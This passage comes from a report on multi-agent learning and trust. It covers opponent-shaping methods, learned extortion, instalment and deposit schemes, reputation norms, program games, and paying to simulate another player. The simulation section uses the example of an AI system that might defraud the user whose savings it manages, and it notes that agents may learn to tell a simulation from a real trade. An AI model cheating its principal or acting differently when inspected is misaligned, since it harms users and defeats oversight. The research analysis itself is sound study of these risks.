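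LOLA agents can act as if their partner will yield to their pressure while they never have to yield themselves, which researchers call arrogance. Willi and colleagues proved that consistent learning rules can be arrogant too, although many had blamed arrogance on LOLA's mistaken assumption about the partner. An earlier fix, stable opponent shaping, guarantees that learners converge to stable points of the game but keeps that assumption.

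The fault matters most for Friend or Foe, which borders on the game of chicken. A crash in chicken corresponds to both players choosing Foe and losing the pot. In chicken, agents using stable opponent shaping or the usual approximate form of LOLA crashed because neither gave way. Agents using COLA or an exact version of LOLA swerved when the look-ahead rate was high.

### Shaping from experience

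An agent can also discover its influence by watching a partner learn. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) introduces a method called M-FOS, which sets up a second game on top of the first. Each move in the second game is the choice of a strategy for a whole match of the first. The partner learns between matches, and the M-FOS agent tries to maximize its total reward over all of them. It doesn't need a formula for the partner's learning or access to the partner's rewards, but it does need to see either both agents' current parameters or a record of past play. Two M-FOS agents reached tit for tat with each other.

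*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) simplifies this scheme for more complicated environments. The shaper's task is then simply to maximize total reward, so any standard reinforcement-learning method can train it. Training takes many matches because the shaper has to see its partner learn many times.

Other methods reduce the computation within a match. *LOQA* (2024), short for learning with opponent Q-learning awareness, models the partner through estimated action values, which it learns from the rounds played. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, go further and prove that existing shaping methods all implicitly apply one simple rule. The rule concerns an action's advantage, meaning how much better it turns out than the agent's average action in the same situation. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent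 Shaping* (2026) writes it out for any number of agents. With two agents it is

adjusted advantage = own advantage now + β × δ × (discounted sum of own past advantages) × (partner's advantage now)

where β sets the strength of the shaping. Suppose a full bag has an advantage of −1 for the buyer and +3 for the dealer, with β = 1 and δ = 0.9. If the buyer's past advantages sum to +1, the adjusted advantage is −1 + 0.9 × 1 × 3 = 1.7, and the buyer becomes more likely to leave a full bag again. If they sum to −1, the adjusted advantage is −3.7. The agent thus helps a partner with whom things have gone well and harms one with whom they have gone badly. The rule needs no second derivatives, and researchers have since used it on language models.

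### Building reciprocity in

*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) reaches a similar product by a different route. Its agents, called Reciprocators, keep a running balance of how far the partner's actions have raised or lowered their expected return compared with a baseline. In each round a Reciprocator receives an extra reward:

extra reward = balance so far × effect of its current action on the partner's return

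After good treatment the balance is positive, so the Reciprocator earns the extra reward by helping. After bad treatment it earns the reward by doing harm. A partner that maximizes only its own payoff then does better by helping the Reciprocator. Advantage Alignment derives its product from the agent's own long-run interest, whereas a Reciprocator's designer adds the motive to reciprocate, much as guilt gives a contestant a motive besides the prize money. The Reciprocator therefore depends less on a correct model of the partner's learning, but its designer has to choose how much weight to give the extra reward.

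Clifton and Riché, in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, instead give the agent a plan to enforce. In their setup, the owners of two agents each choose a learning algorithm and then leave the agents to play. A pair of algorithms is a learning equilibrium if neither owner could earn more by submitting a different one. Their algorithm, learning tit for tat (L-TFT), trains one policy to maximize the sum of both players' payoffs and another to minimize the partner's payoff. It follows the first policy until it detects a departure from the plan, then follows the second for one 20-round match.

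Detecting an uncooperative partner is harder than in ordinary tit for tat, because a cooperative partner that is still learning also explores, so a single defection is weak evidence. L-TFT compares how well the partner's recent moves fit learning the cooperative policy with some exploration and how well they fit doing something else. It punishes if the second explanation fits clearly better.

A stricter test makes exploitation less profitable but punishes innocent partners more often. Over the first 4,000 rounds, two agents with a tolerant test averaged 1.78 points each, while two with a strict test averaged only about 1.5 because of these mistaken punishments. But an exploiter that could simulate the tolerant test, and defected whenever it expected to pass, earned 2.04 and left the tolerant agent with 1.18. The same exploiter earned only 0.38 against a strict agent. In longer runs, every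 combination of these agents reached almost full cooperation. A naive selfish learner never did, and L-TFT punished it but earned low payoffs itself.

### Extortion

An agent that can shape how its partner learns may be able to earn more than it would from fair cooperation. In the bag exchange, suppose a buyer answers a full bag with a full bag only 60% of the time, and always answers an empty bag with an empty one. A dealer who leaves full bags every month then averages 0.8 points, which is more than the dealer could earn in any other way if all months count equally. A learning dealer will therefore learn to leave full bags, even though the buyer cheats it 40% of the time. The buyer then averages 2.8 points, compared with 2 from honest trade.

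This is extortion, a kind of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson analyzed in 2012. In the closed-bag exchange, fear limits how far extortion can go. If a buyer answered fewer than half of the dealer's full bags with full bags, the dealer would earn more by alternating between full and empty bags, and so would stop cooperating steadily. Friend or Foe has no such limit. With a pot of 4, an extorter can choose Friend after only one in ten of its partner's Friends. If the partner always chooses Friend, the extorter averages 3.8 points and the partner averages 0.2. The partner still couldn't earn more in the long run by playing differently, because it risks nothing by choosing Friend.

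M-FOS learned to extort without any instruction to do so. It first played tit for tat until a naive partner was cooperative enough, and then began to exploit it. The rescaled scores of the main pairings are:

| Agent and partner | Agent's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner with naive learner | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| LOLA with naive learner | 1.44 | 0.92 |
| LOLA with LOLA | 1.92 | 1.92 |
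| M-FOS with naive learner | 2.98 | −0.28 |
| Tolerant L-TFT with a copy | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| Tolerant L-TFT with its exploiter | 1.18 | 2.04 |

The experiments differed in length and in how they averaged the rounds, so small differences mean little, but the gap between LOLA and M-FOS is large. A naive partner gained 0.92 points from learning against LOLA, while learning against M-FOS left it worse off than if it had defected in every round. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that M-FOS commonly exploits naive learners when it trains against them and reciprocates when it trains against itself.

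Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, argue that extortion is a stage on the way to cooperation. Their learning-aware agents began by extorting naive learners, even when they started from pure defection. When two of these extorters played each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more until both cooperated. Agents that trained only with other learning-aware agents never escaped mutual defection, because none of them could watch a partner learn and discover that its own behavior mattered. In a mixed group, training with naive learners moved the agents away from defection, while training with other learning-aware agents moved them away from extortion.

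LOLA fits this account. A LOLA agent models its partner as a naive learner that starts from the partner's present strategy. If the agent simulates only a few learning steps, the simulated partner still resembles the real one, and two LOLA agents cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues found that agents simulating 20 steps instead learned to extort. A fresh naive learner gave in to such an agent, but two of these agents scored poorly together because each tried to extort the other.

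They also had to correct how shapers assign credit. Naive learners usually update after a batch of many parallel games, so one move in one game barely changes them, but that small change affects every game in the next batch. M-FOS gives too much weight to the current game and too little to this later effect. The new rule, COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients), weights both correctly. Neural networks that were trained with it and remembered several matches cooperated with each other and extorted naive learners, without being told which kind of opponent they faced. The same networks trained with the M-FOS rule all ended up defecting.

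The pattern held in a game where two players eat apples that grow only if someone cleans a nearby river. COALA-PG agents divided the cleaning fairly between themselves but extorted naive partners, getting them to do more than their share. Those partners still earned more than they did against agents trained by the other methods.

These results only partly answer the objection, because shapers cooperate with agents that can resist exploitation and exploit the rest. A shaper that mostly meets naive learners has little reason to stop extorting them.

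### Inferring the partner during play

Earlier methods required one agent to watch another learn across matches. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) removed this division of roles in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents played matches of 100 rounds, and each agent used a network that remembered the whole match. Half of each agent's matches were against another learner. In the rest, the partner followed a fixed strategy, with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents had to work out from the moves which kind of partner they were facing.

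Two quite different training methods led to cooperation between learners, on average over ten runs. The agents ended up defecting if they trained without the fixed partners, or if the researchers told them at the start what kind of partner they had. In both cases the agents no longer needed to adapt during a match.

Weis and colleagues explain the result by studying the process in steps. An agent that had trained only against fixed strategies learned to find the best reply to each within a match. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. Because the frozen agent still adapted to its opponent during a match, the new agent could lead it into one-sided cooperation. With one training method, the new agent averaged about 2.5 points a round, more than the 2 from honest cooperation. With the other, it averaged about 1.8, still more than the frozen agent. When two agents that had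 learned this kind of extortion trained together, each drew the other into cooperating within the match, and training then made the cooperation permanent.

So an agent that adapts quickly can be extorted, and two agents that can extort each other have reason to cooperate. But this cooperation is fragile. With the simpler training method, pairs of extorters moved toward cooperation at first, but some later fell into mutual defection. The matches also had a fixed length, so perfectly rational players would defect in the last round and therefore in every round before it. These networks were too small to learn that, but more capable ones might.

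In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), agents estimated how cooperative, reciprocal and predictable their partner was while they played. Better estimates raised cooperation only modestly. The weight an agent gave to its partner's payoff mattered far more, and once that weight reached 0.5, the agents cooperated almost all the time with or without the better estimates. In *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026), agents shape their partner's beliefs about them rather than its strategy. This can improve behavior in simple games, but in more complex games with hidden roles, the results depend heavily on how well the agent estimates payoffs.

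### Sharing or taking turns

Two agents that can both reward and punish still have to agree on what deserves punishment. In the prisoner's dilemmas above, this is easy because steady mutual cooperation gives the pair a higher total than any other pattern. But in Friend or Foe, the total is the same whether the players share each time, take turns, or let one of them win two pots out of three.

L-TFT's cooperative policy maximizes the sum of both payoffs, and in the bag exchange only the fair swap does this. In Friend or Foe, that goal would give an L-TFT agent no reason to prefer an even split, and two such agents might learn to enforce different splits.

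Agents with mismatched strategies can lose much of the money. Suppose one agent chooses Friend until its partner chooses Foe, and then always chooses Foe, while the other tries to take turns winning the pot and starts by choosing Foe. The first agent treats that opening move as a betrayal. If the second keeps alternating, they lose half of all later pots, and if it retaliates too, they lose all of them. Two turn-takers who both believe that the first turn is theirs choose Foe together and then Friend together, and average a quarter of the pot each. Tit for tat, by contrast, loses no pots with a turn-taker, because copying its partner's last move makes the two alternate.

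Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, paired agents that had trained separately. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents from different training runs all cooperated. The researchers then used a game in which the players earn something only if they choose the same action. If both choose the first action, they earn 4 and 1, which is the larger total. If both choose the second, they earn 2 each, which is fairer. LOLA agents settled on different actions in different runs, so they often failed to coordinate when paired with an agent from another run. A version of tit for tat that enforces a stated standard, such as the highest total or a more equal split, failed in the same way when the two agents had different standards.

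Friend or Foe is symmetric, which should make coordination easier, since an even split is the obvious choice for two people who think about it. LOLA doesn't use this kind of reasoning, and Stastny and colleagues expect it to miscoordinate in the symmetric version of their game too.

Their remedy is to give each agent a set of standards that it will accept. If the partner's moves fit a different standard from the one the agent is using, the agent draws another from its set. It punishes only moves that fit none of them. In their experiments, such agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had nothing in common. However, a stubborn partner can take advantage of this flexibility. In Friend or Foe, suppose an agent will accept either taking equal turns at the pot or letting its partner take it two times in three. If the partner insists on two in three, the agent will end up with a third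 of the pots.

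## What can make a single exchange safe

Retaliation and opponent shaping both depend on later rounds, so neither works between two traders who will never meet again. People in that position can usually go to court, but software agents often can't, because they may operate under different laws and an agent that has cheated can easily vanish. Such agents can still trade if something reduces the gain from cheating or lets a trader learn more about its partner before handing over a bag. The figures in the examples are original calculations unless a study is named.

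### Delivery in instalments

Sandholm and Lesser (1995), in *Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems*, worked out when two agents can complete a trade without enforcement. The agents split the goods and the money into parts and take turns handing them over. The trade is safe if, at every step, each side gains more by continuing than by vanishing with what it already has.

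Suppose goods are worth 10 to the buyer and cost the seller 6, and the price is 8, so each side gains 2. If the seller delivers everything at once, a buyer who leaves without paying keeps an extra 8. The seller could instead deliver the goods in eight equal parts, with the buyer paying 1 after each, so that the buyer never owes more than 1.

| Payment due | Buyer's total gain from leaving now | Buyer's total gain from finishing | Temptation to leave |
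|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.25 | 2 | −0.75 |
| 4th | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 6th | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 8th | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The seller is never tempted to leave, because each part it has been paid for earns a profit and leaving would give up the profit on the rest. The buyer's temptation is greatest at the last payment, where it is 8/n if the exchange is split into n parts. If the buyer would lose 1 in reputation by leaving, eight parts are just enough to offset the temptation.

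If the buyer loses nothing by leaving, splitting the trade into parts cannot make it safe, however many parts there are. The buyer will not make the last payment, so the seller will not hand over the last part, and the same reasoning carries back to the first part. The monthly swaps in the forest fail in the same way when both traders know which month is the last.

The order of payment also matters. If the buyer pays before each part instead of after it, the seller has the last chance to cheat, and would save only the cost of the last part, 6/n. Six parts are then enough if cheating would lose the seller 1 in reputation.

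Despotovic and Aberer, in *Trust-Aware Delivery of Composite Goods*, express the general rule as two limits on the total paid so far:

- lower limit = value to the buyer of the goods delivered so far − the buyer's gain from the whole trade
- upper limit = the seller's cost for those goods + the seller's gain from the whole trade.

The buyer does better by leaving if it has paid less than the lower limit, and the seller does better by leaving if the buyer has paid more than the upper limit. If each side has a reputation worth 1, the lower limit falls by 1 and the upper limit rises by 1, and the same goods can then change hands safely in only three parts. The buyer pays 1 in advance, 3 after the first part, 3 after the second and 1 after the third. The seller could gain 1 by leaving just before the last delivery, and the buyer could gain 1 by leaving just after it, so neither could gain more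 than the value of the reputation it would lose.

Real goods rarely come in equal parts, and whether an exchange is safe can depend on the order in which they are delivered. Sandholm and Lesser give a fast algorithm that finds a safe order, if one exists, when the parts are independent. If the value of one part depends on which others have arrived, the problem is too hard to solve quickly in general. *eMediator* (Sandholm, 1999) describes a working trading server that included such a planner for anonymous buyers and sellers.

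Instalments replace a closed bag with a series of smaller bags that the traders open as they go. They do not make a closed bag safe, and they do not help someone selling a single diamond, which cannot be delivered in parts.

### Deposits

A trader with no reputation to lose can risk a deposit instead. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) describes a scheme by Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari for trading digital goods. Both sides pay a deposit into a smart contract, a blockchain program that releases money only under conditions fixed in advance. Each side gets its deposit back only if the trade succeeds. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari proved that if the deposits are large enough, honesty is the only equilibrium in which each side acts in its own interest at every step.

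That result would not hold if both traders left their bags at the same moment. Suppose each trader deposits 3 points, and both lose their deposits unless both bags are full. If the dealer's bag is full, the buyer gets 2 for a full bag and 4 − 3 = 1 for an empty one. If the dealer's bag is empty, the buyer gets −4 for a full bag and −3 for an empty one. Exchanging two full bags is now an equilibrium, but so is exchanging two empty ones, as before, so the deposits have turned the prisoner's dilemma into a kind of stag hunt.

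A single exchange is safe if the dealer sees the buyer's bag before filling its own. The dealer answers a full bag with a full bag, because 2 is more than 1, so the buyer leaves a full bag. Any deposit above 2, which is the greed in this game, also makes the exchange safe.

Another solution is a contract that keeps a trader's deposit only if that trader cheats. With 3 points at stake, handing over a full bag is then the better choice whatever the other trader does. But this requires a way to determine who cheated. A program can check that a file is the right one but not what is in a physical bag, and the scheme by Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari works only for digital goods.

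Sandholm and Wang, in *(Im)possibility of Safe Exchange Mechanism Design*, use one framework for reputation, deposits of this sort and other devices to study which exchanges can be made safe. The answer depends on whether there is a trusted third party, which may need to step in only if the exchange fails. It also depends on the costs of transferring goods, of defecting and of escrow, in which the third party holds the goods or money until both sides have delivered. If each of the eight deliveries above cost both traders 0.3, the total delivery cost would exceed the whole gain from trade.

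### When one trader goes first

Without a deposit, letting the dealer see the buyer's bag puts all the risk on the buyer. Economists call this the trust game, in which one player may send money to another, who may return some of it or keep everything. In the bag game, both players get 0 if the buyer stays at home. If the buyer leaves a full bag, the dealer can complete the trade, which gives each player 2 points, or keep the money, in which case the dealer gets 4 and the buyer loses 1.

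Reinforcement learners do badly here. Suppose a buyer and a dealer follow the replicator equation and neither remembers past rounds. The buyer does better by leaving a full bag only if the dealer is honest more than a third of the time. The dealer gains 2 by cheating each time a full bag arrives, so it becomes less honest, most quickly when the buyer is most trusting.

If the buyer and dealer both start out cooperating 50% of the time, the buyer's rate of leaving full bags rises to 54% and then falls toward zero. By then the dealer would complete only about 3% of trades. A dealer that starts out more honest ends up slightly less honest. If it starts at 90%, the buyer's rate climbs to 88%, which gives the dealer many more chances to learn to cheat, and it ends up honest only about 0.2% of the time. In both cases trade stops, and the dealer's honesty then stays where it is because no more bags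 arrive for it to learn from.

A dealer of this kind never connects its cheating with the buyer's later absence. The dealer would no longer gain from cheating if it immediately lost more than 2 points of future business each time. This requires buyers to keep track of who cheats.

### Estimating a partner's honesty

The simplest record is a running average. After each round the buyer updates its estimate of the chance that the dealer will cooperate:

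new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × outcome

where the outcome is 1 if the dealer cooperated and 0 if it cheated. With α = 0.2 and a starting estimate of 0.5, one fair trade raises the estimate to 0.6, and a theft after that lowers it to 0.48.

Another method counts all past trades equally and estimates honesty as (fair trades + 1)/(all trades + 2). It reacts more slowly than the running average when a dealer changes its behavior. After 18 fair trades and then two thefts, it still gives 86%, while the running average has dropped to 63%. A dealer that builds trust to abuse it later can therefore steal for longer from a buyer that uses this method.

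In a one-shot exchange of closed bags, a selfish trader should always leave an empty bag, regardless of either estimate. Estimates matter when an agent has to decide whether to go first or how much to risk at a time. In the trust game above, the buyer should leave a full bag if its estimate is above one third.

Despotovic and Aberer use estimates to rescue trades that have no safe schedule. The buyer first pays as much in advance as it safely can. The seller then delivers a risky part if

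cost of the part ≤ (gain from the whole trade − lowest acceptable expected gain)/(1 − chance that the buyer is honest).

In the earlier example the seller's gain is 2. If it will settle for an expected gain of 1.5 and thinks the buyer is 90% likely to be honest, it can risk parts that cost up to 5, so two deliveries are enough. If it thinks the buyer is only 50% likely to be honest, the limit falls to 1 and it needs six deliveries. This limits the risk but doesn't remove it, because a dishonest buyer still leaves with the goods, and the seller will set the wrong limit if it misjudges how likely the buyer is to be honest.

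### Experiments with trust-based learners

In *Trust-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents in the Iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Babashov and Gini (2026) gave learning agents several kinds of trust estimate. One kind used the running average. Another, modeled on an earlier system called TRAVOS, combined the agent's own counts with reports from witnesses, and a "hearsay" version used only the reports. A Bayesian version estimated whether the opponent was a cooperator, a reciprocator or a defector. Each agent played five 25-round matches against each of 47 fixed strategies.

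The TRAVOS-like and hearsay agents averaged 63.3 points per match, the running-average agent 61.4 and the Bayesian agent 53.6. Steady mutual cooperation would have earned 75 points. Witness reports seemed to help most against opponents that probe for weakness, where the TRAVOS-like and hearsay agents scored 50.4 and the running-average agent 33.2.

These scores are weak evidence. The overall gap between the agents with and without witnesses could easily be due to chance (p = 0.69). The TRAVOS-like and hearsay agents have identical scores against every group of opponents, although one of them is supposed to ignore its own experience, which suggests that the two methods did not really differ in practice. Babashov and Gini did not test the same learner without a trust estimate, so the experiment can't show that trust helped.

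The game was also chicken rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection gave each player −1, less than the 0 for cooperating with a defector. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the closed-bag exchange, which is a prisoner's dilemma.

*In Trust We Survive* (Chen, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) compares trusting learners with ordinary ones. Its agents don't track individual partners. Each has a trust level between −1 and 1 that rises after good outcomes, falls after harmful ones and drifts back toward its long-run average. An agent explores more when its trust level is unstable, and sticks to what it has learned when the level is high and conditions look safe.

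Chen and colleagues tested this in a tower with one agent on each of four floors. A platform carries four units of food down from the top, and each agent may take up to two. All four survive if everyone takes one, but an agent's reward is the food it eats, and the agents change floors at random after every round. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Monte Carlo control, never reached stable cooperation. The trust-based agents succeeded more than 90% of the time. When they were forced to be greedy for the first 200 episodes, they returned to that level after about 3,000. In a second test, where agents harvested renewable resources from a grid, agents with trust clashed less often and preserved more of the resources than the same learners without it.

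Their third test used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which made it a repeated closed-bag exchange, and the opponents played fixed strategies such as tit for tat and always defect. The trust-based agent had the highest success rate, defined as the share of games in which an agent averaged more than 2.5 points a round. An agent can pass that mark by defecting against a partner that always cooperates, so the measure rewards exploitation as well as trust. Because the opponents did not learn, the test also does not show how two trust-based learners would treat each other.

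### Reputation among strangers

A trader who meets a new partner every time has no past experience with that partner, but other traders may have. Indirect reciprocity means helping those with a good reputation in order to keep a good reputation oneself.

Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, studied it with 50 Q-learners in a one-sided version of the donation game, in which only one agent in each pair could give. Everyone could see whether the recipient's reputation was good or bad, and a social norm then gave the donor a new reputation. They analyzed many norms, including these four:

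| Norm | Helps a good agent | Refuses a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Refuses a bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |

Image scoring undermines itself because an agent that refuses to help a cheat gets a bad reputation, and others then refuse to help that agent too. Simple standing and stern judging avoid this by treating such a refusal as justified. In the mathematical part of the study, where the recipient gained five times what the helper gave up, both norms could keep cooperation stable.

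Cooperation was harder to learn. Even when the benefit was ten times the cost, the Q-learners failed to reach the cooperative state consistently under some norms that had passed the analysis. Stern judging lost very little cooperation, but at lower benefit-to-cost ratios its success depended heavily on how many agents started with cooperative habits.

One reason may be that a donor gives something up at once and benefits only when somebody later helps it. In the model, an agent credits whatever it receives to its last action as a donor, so it can learn the link between helping and being helped, but chance easily obscures that link. In the donation game closest to the closed-bag exchange, the recipient gains only twice what the donor gives up. Agents that start out as cheats may therefore not learn to trade honestly through reputation alone.

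Smit and Santos mainly studied what happens when agents can also see which of two groups a partner belongs to, with 45 agents in one group and 5 in the other. If the majority always defects, the minority cannot sustain cooperation even among its own members, but a defecting minority does not have this effect on the majority. Some norms that judge dealings with outsiders differently led to a stable state in which the majority cooperated only with its own members.

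### False reports

A reputation is only as reliable as the reports it is based on. In the TRAVOS-like method, an agent averages witnesses' reports about a partner, weighting each by how credible it finds the witness, and combines the result with its own estimate. The less experience it has with the partner, the more weight it gives the witnesses.

Suppose a buyer has had three fair trades and one theft with a dealer, which gives an estimate of 0.67. A witness with a credibility of 0.8 reports 0.9, and another with a credibility of 0.2 reports 0.2. The average of their reports, weighted by credibility, is 0.76. If the buyer gives this average the same weight as their own experience, the final estimate is 0.71. If the more credible witness lies and reports 0.1 instead, the final estimate falls to 0.39. Weighting reports by credibility protects the buyer from known liars, but not from a witness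 that has told the truth until now.

Babashov and Gini included an "adversarial" agent that reverses its reports. It scored 45.2, significantly less than three of the other four agents. This is the liar's own score, and they attribute it partly to the agent's habit of defecting, so it is weak evidence of how much the lies hurt anyone who believed them. In the study by Smit and Santos, observers assigned the wrong reputation 1% of the time, always by accident.

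A rough calculation suggests how much error such a system can bear. Suppose an agent receives help about as often as it has the chance to give it, and everyone else helps only those with a good reputation. If observers get a fraction e of reputations backwards, honest behavior raises the chance of a good reputation by 1 − 2e. Giving is worthwhile if

(1 − 2e) × benefit > cost.

Traders stop gaining from honesty once 25% of reputations are wrong if the benefit is twice the cost, or once 45% are wrong if the benefit is ten times the cost. Deliberate lies could do more harm than random ones, because liars can target the traders whose reputations matter most.

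A cheat may also escape its reputation by changing its name. In the trade with eight instalments, the buyer paid because it would have lost 1 by leaving. If a new identity costs only 0.5, the buyer's reputation is worth at most 0.5 to it, and the seller needs sixteen instalments.

### Choosing a partner

Knowing who cheats is most useful to an agent that can find another partner. Ren and Zeng's Q-learners on a grid, described earlier, learned to refuse cheats and cooperated more as a result. In a single closed-bag exchange, refusing gains a trader nothing unless it frees them to find a better partner. A trader who stays at home gets 0, while one who leaves an empty bag gets 0 from a cheat and 4 from an honest partner.

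Suppose unattached traders meet at random each month, with a discount factor of 0.9 and no records of past behavior. Honest traders stay with a partner unless that partner cheats them. Cheats take what they can and move on. The honest traders do better than the cheats if between about 7% and 40% of those looking for a partner are honest. If the share is lower, honest traders are cheated too often before they find each other, and if it is higher, the cheats find so many victims that cheating earns more.

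Once two honest traders meet, they stop looking for new partners, which leaves mostly cheats in the pool. So a population can contain many honest traders even though most strangers are dishonest. It can't be entirely honest if a cheat can find a new victim each month, because the cheat would then earn 4 points a month and an honest trader 2.

A long enough delay in finding a new partner can make honesty the better strategy. If a trader who leaves has to sit out one month, cheating an otherwise honest population still earns slightly more than honesty at any discount factor below 1. With two months out, honesty earns more once the discount factor is above about 0.62. Markets where new partners are very easy to find can therefore be worse for trust, unless reputations follow the traders.

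### Programs that read each other

Unlike people, software agents can show each other their code. In a program game, each player submits a program to act for it, and each program can read the other before choosing. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the name in 2004, though the idea goes back to the 1980s.

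The simplest cooperative program leaves a full bag if the other trader's program has exactly the same text, and an empty one otherwise. If both traders submit it, they earn 2 points each. A trader who submits anything else receives an empty bag and gets at most 0. This makes honest trade an equilibrium in a game played once, without reputation or deposits. But one extra space in either program prevents the trade, and two companies that wrote their programs separately would not trade.

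A more tolerant program can simulate the other one and copy its move. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, so each needs a way to stop. Suppose that with probability ε a program leaves a full bag without simulating its partner, and otherwise simulates its partner and copies the move. Two copies of this program always cooperate, after an average of 1/ε nested runs, or ten if ε is 0.1. A cheat receives a full bag only with probability ε. If ε is at most one third, no program does better against this one in the closed-bag exchange than an honest program does.

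Friend or Foe is slightly less secure. Against the same program with ε = 0.1, a player does best by choosing Foe about 6% of the time, but that raises its winnings from 50% of the pot to only 50.1%.

Other researchers have designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will. This works for short programs written in a suitable form. Nobody can yet prove much about how a large trained neural network will behave, so running the network to see what it does is more realistic.

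Full access may not be necessary. In a framework by Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass, players are "translucent": a player who decides to deviate from a plan may reveal that decision before acting. Suppose a trader who detects a planned theft leaves an empty bag too. Honesty is then at least as good as theft if the chance of detection reaches the retaliation threshold, which is one half in both the closed-bag exchange and Friend or Foe.

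### Paying to simulate the other player

Program games assume that both players can read each other's programs without giving up any payoff. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies a case in which only one player can simulate the other, and must give up some payoff to do so.

In the main example, Alice is thinking of letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If the system is honest, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. If it is not, Bobble takes the whole $150,000. Alice expects to be robbed, so she declines. Bobble then lets her pay $7,000 to run the system in a sandbox and see what it would do.

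Alice can't always pay for the simulation in equilibrium, because Bobble would then always be honest and she would be wasting her money. Instead, she simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts blindly, which leaves Bobble as well off being honest as cheating. Bobble cheats 7% of the time, which makes the simulation worth exactly what it costs. On average Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000, whereas before both gained nothing. Another equilibrium remains, in which Alice expects fraud and walks away without checking.

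Alice would check just as often if checking were cheaper, because her rate depends on Bobble's temptation, which stays the same. Bobble would cheat less, only 1% of the time if a check cost $1,000. Above $20,000, checking is no longer worth it and the deal falls through.

Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose both players would be better off than in any equilibrium of the original game if the simulated player could commit to an action the other could see. Then, except in cases with certain ties, allowing simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both, provided that simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

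The closed-bag exchange does not meet this condition. A buyer who simulates the dealer and finds it honest still does best by leaving an empty bag. The buyer learns nothing it can use, so it wouldn't simulate if doing so reduced its payoff even slightly. The same is true in Friend or Foe. One-sided simulation removes the doubt about the other player, but a selfish player in either game would cheat even without that doubt.

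Taking turns does help. When the buyer goes first, only the dealer has to be trusted, and the buyer can simulate the dealer before leaving a bag. If each simulation takes 0.1 points off the buyer's score, the buyer simulates half the time and the dealer cheats in 10% of trades. The buyer then averages 1.7 points and the dealer 2, close to the 2 points each would get from honest trade. Trade remains possible until a simulation takes off more than about 0.67 points.

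Simulation can also destroy existing trust. In another example by Kovařík and colleagues, two people can start a business that would earn them 100 each, and one of them would protect their share with a four-letter password. The partner wouldn't try to guess it, because there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess means jail. But a partner who could easily simulate the other's choice would learn the password and steal the money. The other person expects this and refuses to start the business, so both end up with nothing.

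Trading agents have secrets of this kind too. A seller who can run the buyer's program to check that it pays may also discover the highest price it would accept. In the instalment example, that would let the seller ask for nearly 10 instead of 8, leaving the buyer little reason to trade.

The ability to simulate can hurt the player who has it, even when simulation is free and optional. Kovařík and colleagues give a game in which the simulator would normally earn 2 and the other player 1. If the other player knows its choice will be seen, it can commit to an action that earns it 2 and leaves the simulator with 1.

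All these results assume that the simulation is accurate, including the outcome of any random choice the other agent makes. They also assume that the agent can't tell a simulation from the real trade, which Kovařík and colleagues expect to become harder to ensure as AI systems become more capable. The other side might supply false code, or change it after the inspection. Even if its owner is honest, a learning agent may change after the buyer inspects it because it may keep learning.

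## Barter, theft and sharing in simulated worlds

In the closed-bag exchange, a trader cooperates by choosing one of two options. In a simulated world, an agent has to find goods, carry them to a partner, hand them over and keep others from taking them, and it learns all this from reward alone. It may fail to trade because cheating earns more reward, as in the payoff tables, or because it never discovers how to trade, which the tables don't cover. As before, calculations without a named source are original to this report.

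### From a world to a table

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, by Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind (2017), introduces a way to compare simulated worlds with the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers choose a measure of behavior, such as how often an agent attacks the other, and set two cut-offs. Agents below the lower cut-off count as cooperators, those above the upper one as defectors, and the rest as neither. To get both types, the researchers train agents in different versions of the world, such as ones with plenty of food or very little. They then pair the trained agents, let them play many episodes and average the rewards.

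Suppose two peaceful agents paired together collect 50 apples each, and two aggressive agents collect 30 each. If an aggressive agent paired with a peaceful one collects 70 and leaves the other with 15, then T = 70, R = 50, P = 30 and S = 15. Greed (T − R) is 20 and fear (P − S) is 15, so this hypothetical world contains a prisoner's dilemma.

Leibo and colleagues call a world a sequential social dilemma if R is above both P and S, 2R is above T + S, and there is some greed or fear. The closed-bag exchange meets these conditions, while Friend or Foe just misses the 2R condition, as described earlier.

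The resulting table depends on which agents the researchers include. In the apple game below, the cooperators had trained where apples were plentiful, so some of their losses to aggressive agents may come from inexperience with scarcity rather than from being peaceful.

### Apples and wolves

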